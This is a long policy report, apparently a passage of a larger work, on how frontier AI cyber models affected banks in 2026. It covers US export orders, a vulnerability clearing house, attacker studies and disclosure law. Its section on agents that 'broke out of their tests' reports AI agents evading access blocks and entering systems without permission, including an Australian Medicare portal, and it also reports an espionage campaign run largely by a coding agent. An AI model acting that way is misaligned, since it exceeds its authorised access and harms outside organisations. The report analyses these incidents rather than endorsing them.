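The new safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says it blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, which hinders defenders' work.

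The order did show that a government can act quickly. With one letter, the US government cut off users worldwide from two models three days after their release. That speed would be valuable if somebody found a way to unlock all of a model's dangerous abilities. In this case the order probably did little to hinder attackers, since GPT-5.5 and other capable models remained available. It also worked only because Anthropic controlled access to the models and obeyed. The government could not have recalled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

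### Banks outside the United States

Foreign defenders had gained access only recently. Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions got access to Mythos on 2 June, ten days before the order. Crisanto and colleagues also list Swift, the Belgian-based network banks use to send each other payment instructions, among those given access.

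In *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), a transcript published by Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA), finance minister Satsuki Katayama said on 16 June that a suspension was not necessarily a major issue because Japan was still setting up its testing environment. Katayama was more concerned that three days of worldwide release might already have increased the risk of attacks. Japan had raised this with the United States but had not received a precise official explanation, so it had to plan for the worst without knowing whether the danger was real.

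By 24 June Japan had alternatives to Mythos. A second FSA transcript records that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had given Japan's three largest banks access to CodeMender, a tool that finds flaws and writes patches. OpenAI was already supplying the banks. Katayama welcomed Alphabet's having data centres in Japan, because the banks would not have to send their source code abroad. Bessent had told Katayama that Mythos would return shortly.

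British banks had less to lose from the cutoff. Croft reports that OpenAI had offered access to its model to banks in the EU and Canada, then in the UK and Japan, when most companies with Mythos were American technology firms. OpenAI's model had done about as well as the early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's tests.

It is unclear how much of Project Glasswing stopped. The order named only the two new models, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, which should have included the older Mythos Preview. But the ESRB said the programme had effectively been halted, and Katayama said simply that Mythos was suspended.

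The interruption would have done more harm a few months later. A bank that loses its best model halfway through checking and repairing hundreds of flaws has to finish with a weaker one, and may have to rebuild its tools to suit it. National Law Review warns that companies may not know where they depend on a model, because internal tools can send requests to it automatically or switch to the newest version. A US bank could face the same problem if its foreign employees use such tools.

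### Sovereign access risk and strategic dependence

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, calls this dependence on a foreign government's decisions "sovereign access risk". APRA's Therese McCarthy Hockey introduced the term in a June speech. She took no view on whether the US order was justified, but told boards to treat a frontier model like any other critical supplier. She said they should know what they use it for, who controls access, where it runs, what data it handles and what they would do without it.

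APRA's earlier review of 11 financial firms found that some relied heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. A second provider, the usual remedy, would help them survive an ordinary outage but would give them much less protection against a government order. Japan's three options in June all came from American companies, and a broader US order could have removed all three at once.

No government can remotely switch off an open-weight model running on a bank's own servers. But the leading open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, and many are Chinese. By October US supervisors were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed models, so an international bank that switched to one might face a new political problem. Banks may be wise to keep a weaker model ready as a fallback for the most important work, along with enough skilled staff to carry on without any model.

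The ESRB thinks Europe is more exposed than other large economies. Of the leading providers its financial sector uses, only the French company Mistral is based in the EU. The ESRB also warns that other governments could permanently classify frontier models as dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses), as governments once did with encryption. Controls might then affect academic and industrial research as well as banks.

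It also warns that investors could lose confidence in European institutions that lack good defences, which would raise those institutions' funding costs and send business elsewhere. An interruption of less than three weeks is unlikely to have that effect, but a lasting gap in access between US and European banks could, particularly if attackers obtained comparable models in the meantime.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

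On 26 June, the day the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government had asked the company to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and that the company had told the government who they were. Quartz puts the number of partners at about 20. CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The government then approved a general release, which began on 9 July.

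| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 9 June, to the public | 9 June, to selected defenders | 26 June, to about 20 partners |
| Government action | Licence requirement after release | Licence requirement after release | Request before release |
| Who lost access | All customers | All users | Nobody |
| Wider access | Worldwide on 1 July | About 100 US organisations from 26 June | General release from 9 July |

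The preview caused much less disruption because no bank had built anything on GPT-5.6. OpenAI also had a chance to address the government's concerns before the public could use the model. But a government may still intervene after a model has been tested and released. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with US officials and AISI before launch, and still received the order three days after the launch.

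Accounts of the preview differ on how much control the government had. OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating, while Quartz called the result a "government-curated access list". If officials could veto a partner, they were deciding without published criteria which companies would get a three-day or three-month head start on attackers. OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps good tools from defenders and from partners in other countries.

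OpenAI could in principle have refused. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June set up only a voluntary framework. Under it, developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the export-control bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow that route. After what had happened to Anthropic, a company would need to be very confident to refuse such a request. Foreign supervisors have no formal say in the choice of partners, so a bank abroad that wants early access has to persuade both an American company and the US government.

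## Gold Eagle: a government clearing house for flaws found by AI

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which also covered early access to frontier models, directed the Treasury to form a clearing house for software flaws. A clearing house is a central office that collects reports of flaws, removes duplicates and helps to get the worst flaws fixed. The White House (2026) announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in reports.

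AI had made such an office more useful by increasing the number of reports. According to SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise*, the main public catalogue of software flaws gained more than 67,000 entries between January and 18 September 2026. One forecast put the total for the year at about 96,000.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the clearing house to coordinate searches so that participants don't all scan the same software, to find and confirm flaws, and to organise repairs and the distribution of patches. The Treasury leads and must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the Department of War (the administration's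 name for the Department of Defense). The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence, represents the Department of War.

The order doesn't explain why the Treasury leads the clearing house. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) notes that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. *The Trump AI Executive Order*, a briefing by the law firm Much Shelist, calls the choice smart because the Treasury is close to the bank regulators and will treat financial firms as its main users.

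CISA's role is easier to understand, because it has legal authority to receive reports of flaws in critical infrastructure and already ran a disclosure programme. The NSA can contribute what it knows about foreign hackers and their targets. Its director also decides which AI models are capable enough at cyber tasks to fall under the order's early-access arrangements.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software makers have for decades trusted the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates disclosure. They also have working relationships with CISA, but not with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, would rather restore CISA's lost staff than create another body. The Treasury's inexperience matters less if CISA still does most of the daily work, but the staff cuts make it harder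 for CISA to do so. The order provided no new money, and the White House said Gold Eagle would rely on existing powers and resources.

The order also directed CISA to help community banks and other small operators get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. This help could be more useful than the clearing house to a small bank left out of Project Glasswing.

### How a report moves through the system

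Suppose an AI laboratory finds a serious flaw in an encryption library that hundreds of banks use. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the early stages, and officials outlined the later ones at the launch:

1. The laboratory sends a report to Gold Eagle.
2. Gold Eagle's software checks whether the flaw looks real and whether somebody has already reported it.
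3. If the report meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure, CISA opens a case in VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. The CERT Coordination Center uses this platform to tell the library's maintainers privately.
4. Engineers from government and industry rank the flaw against others and help to fix it.
5. The maintainers release a patch, and the clearing house advises banks and other operators how urgently they need it.

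VINCE is older than Gold Eagle, and CISA tells people with an ordinary finding to keep using VINCE directly. Gold Eagle is meant for the much larger batches of reports that AI produces, and it also searches for flaws itself. A White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models including Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. A month earlier, the government had forced Anthropic to switch off the newest version of Mythos.

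Coordinating searches could prevent a lot of duplicated work, because laboratories with similar models tend to find the same flaws. But as Moussouris notes, coordination works only among those who take part, and researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thinks a more realistic aim is to stop government agencies from repeating one another's scans.

Experts also disagree about how much checking the reports still need. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the concern about AI-generated nonsense was probably a bit outdated, because organisations had learned to separate it from real flaws. But most of the Anthropic reports that curl's maintainer examined were false alarms, which suggests that the concern still applies, at least for well-audited projects.

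In late October, CISA's Jay Gazlay said Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and would use AI to sort them, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. If 200,000 reports arrived in a year and the software safely removed 95% of them, analysts would still have 10,000 to handle, or about 40 every working day. Moussouris says the CERT Coordination Center doesn't have the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

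A laboratory therefore has good reason to contact the maintainers itself, and Lorenc expects most finders to do that first. He sees the clearing house as the place to go when a flaw needs national coordination. A flaw in a library that hundreds of banks use would probably qualify.

### Where nobody can compel a fix

Participation is voluntary at every stage. The laboratory doesn't have to report the flaw to Gold Eagle, the maintainers don't have to fix it, and a bank doesn't have to follow Gold Eagle's recommendation to install the patch. CISA can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but these generally don't apply to companies. A bank supervisor can criticise a bank that leaves a serious flaw unpatched, but has no power over the volunteers who maintain the library. The main pressure on those volunteers is still the finder's threat to publish the flaw.

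The power to give orders might not achieve much anyway. In *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says federal agencies are already missing mandatory deadlines on CISA's list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to use. His main objection is that Gold Eagle may be improving the wrong part of the process, because security teams had more repairs than they could complete even before AI started finding flaws.

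Better ranking would still help those teams. If a bank can install only 50 urgent patches a month, a list of 400 is of little use unless it shows which 50 to install first. Gazlay said that most vulnerabilities can safely be ignored, and urged agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and flaws that attackers are known to exploit. This is sensible when time is short, though a ranking that scores each flaw separately could miss the combinations of minor flaws that UK firms described to the FCA.

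The clearing house is less useful for decentralised finance, where a smart contract may have no operator to contact. The order also refers only to flaws in software, so it is unclear whether Gold Eagle could handle weaknesses in mathematical methods, such as those in the unpublished cryptographic findings of December 2026.

### The legal risk for a bank that reports a flaw

A bank has little reason to tell Gold Eagle about a flaw in its own private software, since it can fix the flaw itself and nobody else runs the code. It has more reason to report a flaw in a shared component, but the report may reveal that the bank uses the component and when it learned of the flaw. If criminals later break in through that flaw, customers or regulators could ask why the bank had not acted sooner.

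The Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle adds to this worry. The OCC, which supervises national banks, is a bureau of the Treasury, so a national bank would be reporting to its supervisor's parent department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned in late July that the government had published no confidentiality rules for Gold Eagle, and advised companies to consider how regulators might use what they shared. A bank can reduce the risk by reporting through the software's maker or a trade body. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says people can also report anonymously through VINCE.

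The main legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, the Act protects companies from liability for sharing information about cyber threats, and from antitrust claims when they work together on security. It also provides confidentiality and some protection from regulatory enforcement. The Act counts security vulnerabilities as threat information, so a report of a flaw should qualify. The alert advises companies to ask their lawyers whether the Act covers everything they would do in Gold Eagle. The Act protects companies when they share information about a flaw, so it probably wouldn't help a bank that reported one and then left it unfixed for months.

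The protection may also be short-lived. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has passed temporary extensions, the latest of which ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House passed a renewal through 2035 as part of its annual defence bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

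At the launch, a senior official told reporters that without a renewal of the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged" (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Companies could still share flaws if the Act lapsed, and the government could offer some protection by contract, but a cautious bank's lawyers would probably advise it to wait.

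### A store of unpatched flaws

An attacker who broke into Gold Eagle's records could find unpatched flaws in many products at once. Moussouris asks why an attacker would hack more than a thousand projects and companies when the flaws are all listed in one place. When Gold Eagle launched, administrators were still building a system for sharing information about flaws with participants without leaks.

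The size of this target depends on how quickly makers fix the flaws. On average, the number of unfixed flaws in the store equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the months each takes to fix. If 1,000 confirmed flaws arrive every month and each takes three months to fix, the store holds about 3,000. Cutting the repair time to one month reduces that to about 1,000. If flaws arrive faster than makers can fix them, the store keeps growing, and so does the damage a break-in could do.

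Government systems have not been reliably secure. In November, hackers got into an unclassified intelligence system. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that they are believed to have used an AI-driven attack framework. The Treasury's financial crimes unit was also investigating an intrusion into its own systems that month. Neither break-in is known to have reached Gold Eagle, but the Treasury leads Gold Eagle.

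US bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem by holding less data. In July they said they would send and store less of the highly sensitive information from bank examinations, partly by reviewing it at the bank. They would also tell banks within 72 hours if data were compromised (Sanneh, 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). Gold Eagle could likewise delete working exploits once a maker has confirmed the flaw, and promptly tell people who reported flaws about a break-in. Analysts might then have to ask for an exploit again when they test the patch, but that seems a minor drawback.

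### Whether intelligence agencies could keep a flaw

The Department of War's involvement raises a different concern, because its NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. The agency can use an unpatched flaw to spy on another government, but only while the software's maker doesn't know about it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them secret.

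An agency that learns of a flaw nobody has made public submits it to a review board. The board includes intelligence and law enforcement agencies as well as departments such as Commerce, Homeland Security and the Treasury. Members weigh the flaw's value for spying or investigations against the harm it could do, considering how widely people use the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. The board can then tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret, and it reviews the secret ones every year. The rules favour disclosure in most cases, but there are exceptions, including for flaws the government obtained under agreements that restrict what it can do with them.

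Neither the executive order nor the White House's launch statement mentions this process. The risk seems fairly low when a laboratory reports a flaw, because the laboratory can tell the software's maker directly or publish after a deadline. An agency could still use the flaw until users had installed the patch. Flaws that Gold Eagle finds with its own models are more worrying, because the government may be the only one that knows about them.

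The volume of findings is also a problem. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. A board used to dozens of cases could not examine thousands one at a time. The simplest solution would be a public rule that every flaw Gold Eagle receives or finds goes to the software's maker without an equities review. Intelligence agencies would lose some useful flaws, but other people's models would probably have found many of them soon anyway. The rule would also give foreign software makers more reason to trust the system.

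### Sharing within the financial industry

Banks already had several groups for warning one another. These groups mostly share information about attacks and advice on defence, and they don't usually manage the repair of other people's software.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | Its member firms, in many countries | Warnings about threats and advice on defence |
| UK Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | The industry and the Bank of England | Voluntary guidance and joint preparation for disruption |
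| Singapore taskforce | The Monetary Authority and the banks' association | Cooperation and guidance on AI-enabled threats |
| Hong Kong's sharing platform | The banking industry, with the Monetary Authority's backing | Threat intelligence |
| Gold Eagle | The Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War | Unpatched flaws and their repair |

The choice between them depends partly on how comfortable a bank is sharing information when its supervisor is involved. FS-ISAC belongs to its members and lets them submit information anonymously, so a bank can warn others without identifying itself to a regulator. In the UK and Singapore, the authorities help lead the work. Banks may be less frank with them, but the authorities can learn early about a problem at several banks and help organise the response.

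None of the financial groups can replace Gold Eagle when a flaw is in a shared library, because the people who have to fix it usually do not belong to those groups. But Gold Eagle is an American system for protecting American infrastructure. A bank in Singapore would get the public patch at the same time as everyone else, but no published rule entitles it to an early warning. FS-ISAC could pass warnings on to its foreign members if Gold Eagle allowed it.

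The software industry has also set up its own schemes, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Chainguard's Athena. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes they will all work together and expects people who find flaws to need a flowchart showing whom to tell and in what order. Without such coordination, several schemes could send maintainers the same report, which is one of the problems Gold Eagle was supposed to solve.

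### Results by December 2026

By early December 2026, the government had published no figures on how many organisations took part in Gold Eagle, how many flaws it had handled or how long the fixes took. At the launch, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Gold Eagle* that the government had not named the companies involved. More than three months later, in late October, Gazlay was still describing what the platform was preparing to do. Outsiders can't tell whether it has helped to fix important flaws in private.

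Moussouris had called in August for a baseline for measuring the results. The government could publish the number of reports, the share that were duplicates and the median time from report to patch without revealing details of any individual flaw. Anthropic already publishes similar totals for its own findings, even though the share patched is low. To show that Gold Eagle makes a difference, the government would also have to compare the program's repair times with those for similar flaws reported directly to the makers.

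## Reports of real misuse and of accidents during testing

Gold Eagle collects reports of software flaws, including many that no attacker has used. Laboratories also learn about actual break-ins, committed either by customers misusing a model or by the laboratories' own agents after escaping from a test. Other organisations could use this information to protect themselves, but in one case in 2026 almost three months passed before the victim heard about a break-in.

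### What banned accounts show about attackers

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, covers the year to March 2026. It matches 13,873 actions by these users to MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

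The score adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the user did or could have done. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so an account with no known victim would score zero. Under Anthropic's formula, someone who builds working malware but hasn't used it yet can still get a high score. This is useful for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means the 56% is not the share of accounts that hurt anyone.

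Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If it explained all of the rise and the mix of attackers had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching serious attackers relative to minor ones. But what attackers asked for changed much less than the scores did. Searches for user accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers probably became more dangerous over the year, but by how much is uncertain.

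The study also found that an attacker's technical skill and number of methods did not predict the rest of the risk score well. The best single sign of a high score was using AI to move around inside a network. The 54 accounts that did this scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection systems to look for the behaviour of the highest-risk users.

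The figures have more serious limits for a bank. They omit attackers Anthropic never caught and banned accounts it knew too little about to classify. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is a rising share of risky accounts, which could happen even if the number of attackers fell. Attackers who switch to an open-weight model also drop out of the data, so stricter safeguards at Anthropic could make its figures look better while the same people kept attacking banks with other tools.

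### The espionage campaign of November 2025

One case in the study got the maximum score of 100. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code, its coding agent. The agent ran commands, exploited flaws and stole passwords, and people intervened at only a few key moments. According to Guru and colleagues, the attackers got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

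Security researchers complained that the November report gave defenders too little technical evidence. Reports on hacking campaigns often list the internet addresses and files that the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their own records for them. Without these details, a bank can't check whether the same AI agent attacked it too.

Anthropic is not known to have answered the complaint directly, but the June study supplies some of the missing information. It lists some of the attackers' methods and counts 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users used. Guru and colleagues conclude that the campaign stood out because the attackers had built software that let the agent link the steps by itself. They also say that Anthropic regularly gives technical indicators to partners in government and industry.

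Private sharing helps those partners, but a small bank is unlikely to be one of them. Secrecy is easiest to justify while an investigation is under way or when the details would identify a victim. It is harder to justify for the attackers' addresses once the company has banned their accounts, because the attackers then know they have been caught.

### The attacks on South Korean banks

The attacks on South Korean financial firms in late September and early October 2026 left more public evidence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that they affected 40,000 people at Yegaram Savings Bank and 25,000 at Shinhan Bank. By 14 October, 16 firms had reported incidents that exposed about 100,000 personal records in total, according to The Korea Times' *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

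The data taken from Shinhan included names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. A fraudster who knows how much somebody earns and can borrow could pose convincingly as a lender. On 6 October the Financial Services Commission, a South Korean regulator, warned customers about phishing and loan scams. The attacker entered support systems, such as a service brokers use to check on loan applications, and did not directly target the core banking networks. Hana Bank said it had not confirmed any losses to its customers.

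The Korean banks disclosed the breaches, and no laboratory is known to have warned them. Lee Hyo-jin (2026), in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, reported that investigators had found traces of ARTEX, a publicly downloadable, Chinese-developed AI agent for security testing. ARTEX has no model of its own and must be connected to one.

On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike supplied the rest of the evidence that the attacker had used AI. Files the attacker had left exposed on servers used in the campaign showed that ARTEX ran mainly on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. The systems the attacker broke into included one bank's staff system and another bank's loan service.

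Some headlines said the attacker had used Claude, which may overstate the role of Anthropic's models, because Claude Code is a program that can send requests to other companies' models, as it did here. CrowdStrike also said the attacker had asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data, but it is unclear whether an Anthropic model answered. If the requests went to another model, Anthropic might have no record of them.

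GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so if the attacker ran a private copy, its maker couldn't see how it was used. Investigators learned about the models only because the attacker was careless with the files. In the opinion article *AI is knocking on banks' doors*, Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, points out that banks can't see what attackers tell their AI systems, so they have to work from traces such as login records. He adds that AI's role at each bank still needs investigation. CrowdStrike has good evidence about the attacker's tools, but it doesn't show how much of each break-in the agent carried out without help.

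The evidence about who the attacker was is weaker still. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the person spoke Chinese and wanted money. It also found personal details in a request to write a CV, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong, China. The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter. Publishing a phone number from an unverified CV does little to help other banks, unlike publishing details of the tools and servers, and could harm someone who had nothing to do with the attacks.

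Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. None of the laboratories is known to have published its own account since. They may have had little to add if the attacker ran the models privately, but a company that hosted any of the sessions could disclose what it saw and whether it closed the attacker's account.

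South Korean President Lee Jae-myung said on 6 October that AI appeared to have played a part in the attacks, as Reuters (2026) reported in *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used*. Police opened an investigation and cautioned that an internet address doesn't show where an attacker is. Most of the 28 addresses they had linked to the attacks were used to hide the attacker's tracks. The financial supervisor promised to conduct its own investigation and hold talks on how to get banks to spend more on security.

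Officials also considered relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside ones, so that banks could use AI for defence. Relaxing them carries a risk, because the separation may be one reason the attacker did not get further.

The banks announced larger security budgets. Shinhan plans to spend 115 billion won (about $85 million) on information security in 2027, nearly 2.8 times its 2026 budget. But a lack of money may not have been the main problem. The Korea Times' *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (2026) reports that KB Kookmin Bank expected to use only 60% of its 2026 security budget, and that 17 of its 1,673 IT employees were dedicated security specialists.

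Another case of misuse came to light through a complaint from one of the victims, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. South Korean police arrested seven people accused of hacking about 90 organisations, stealing 8.2 million records and demanding money to keep them private. Police said AI greatly increased the scale of the hacking. But the alleged ringleader reportedly began using AI heavily only in August 2026, almost a year after the first attacks, so AI can't explain how the group got started.

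### The Binance theft and the evidence about AI

On 29 October, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The previous record was $1.5 billion, stolen from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Two days after the Binance theft, the FBI said North Korea was responsible, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The sister of North Korea's leader called the accusation a provocation.

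Some coverage connected the theft with AI before anyone had explained it. Geo News' *Crypto platform Binance confirms major hack, more than $2.5bn frozen* (2026) noted that neither Binance nor outside observers had said how the theft happened, but ended by saying that many people feared AI could defeat security systems.

Binance's initial report, published on 3 November, does mention AI. The attackers used a fake job interview to infect an employee's computer, then used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). In an earlier attempt in June, an engineer trying to install an AI coding tool downloaded software that the attackers had tampered with.

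The thieves misused their victim's AI tool, but no published evidence shows that they used a model of their own to plan the theft or write the malware. A laboratory or an investigator could hold unreleased records showing that they did. The scale and skill of the attack don't show whether they used one, because the FBI blames the same North Korean group for the Bybit theft, which happened more than a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

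The case is better evidence about the risk of giving a company's own AI tools too much access. Binance has not publicly explained how the attackers used the internal tool, but says it has rebuilt its AI tools and access controls. Its account is preliminary, and independent security firms are still reviewing it.

The theft also fits the earlier pattern in which stolen credentials and devices cost the crypto industry more than faulty code does. According to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026), the security firm CertiK had found the same pattern in the largest breaches of 2026. This theft would still have been possible if a laboratory had found and reported every flaw in Binance's smart contracts.

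Fast warnings limited the damage, even though the facts were still uncertain. On the first day, Binance's founder put the loss at a little over $1 billion, well below the actual total. The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked crypto companies to block them. The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle together froze about $2.4 billion, and by 3 November Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total.

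### Agents that broke out of their tests

Laboratories have also had to report break-ins by their own agents. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, earlier that month, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

Australia waited much longer to hear about an earlier break-in. On 18 June, OpenAI was running an internal test in which its models looked up answers to questions about Australia. One agent got around access blocks on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) reports that the agent also wrote to files on the system. Australian officials found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's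 personal records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing earlier tests | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Australia's deputy prime minister and does not mention it | 75 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
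| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre | 89 |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in | 97 |

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government seems to have known about the break-in for the first 54 days, a period that better monitoring by either could have shortened. OpenAI then knew for 30 days without telling the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the break-in when he met the deputy prime minister.

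Albanese also objected to how OpenAI had sent the notice. OpenAI used a mailbox where researchers report flaws in the agency's systems, even though it was reporting a break-in by its own agent rather than an ordinary vulnerability. Services Australia took another five days to tell the cyber security centre, and the prime minister's office learned of the break-in the following weekend. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also revealed delays within the government.

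The government set up a taskforce to find out what the agent had affected, why nobody had noticed and whether OpenAI had broken the law. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been affected.

Other companies' disclosures were slow too. Google acknowledged on 18 September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission during a safety test in May. Meta also disclosed a break-in by a model it was testing.

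### Whether to wait for the facts

OpenAI's reason for waiting is understandable, because a mistaken warning can cause alarm and waste investigators' time. But a first notice doesn't have to be complete. KB Kookmin Bank initially reported that its breach affected 119 customers and later raised the number to 2,210. The low first figure may have made some customers feel safer than they were, but the early announcement still put people on guard. A laboratory could likewise send a short warning as soon as it has good evidence of a break-in, say what it doesn't know yet, and correct the details later.

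An organisation that learns of an incident early can preserve its records, look for damage and close the route the agent used. Any legal duty to report the incident generally starts only once the organisation knows about it. If the victim were a bank and nobody told it for a month, its supervisor would be uninformed for that month too.

Waiting to report also gives attackers more time, because an agent that gets around a website's defences has probably found a weakness that they could use too. OpenAI said it was helping the Australian organisations deal with potential vulnerabilities. A laboratory has even less reason to delay a private report than others who find vulnerabilities, because its own agent has already shown that the weakness can be exploited.

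## What the law requires labs and financial firms to disclose

OpenAI told the Australian agency about the Medicare break-in 30 days after discovering it, and no AI-specific law clearly required it to do so sooner. California, New York and the European Union have laws on frontier models, but their reporting deadlines start only after an incident, usually one that has caused serious harm. Banks and software makers have much shorter deadlines, but these also start only after an incident or an attack.

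### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any role outsiders played in those assessments (Goodwin, 2025).

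Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, relays campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its older safety policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needs flexibility and said it had argued for a stronger version of the bill.

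SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in lost or damaged property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as a cyberattack or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Few attacks on financial firms would qualify. The thefts from Binance and Bybit were large enough, but there is no published evidence that a model carried out either one by itself.

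Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in probably meets none of these definitions.

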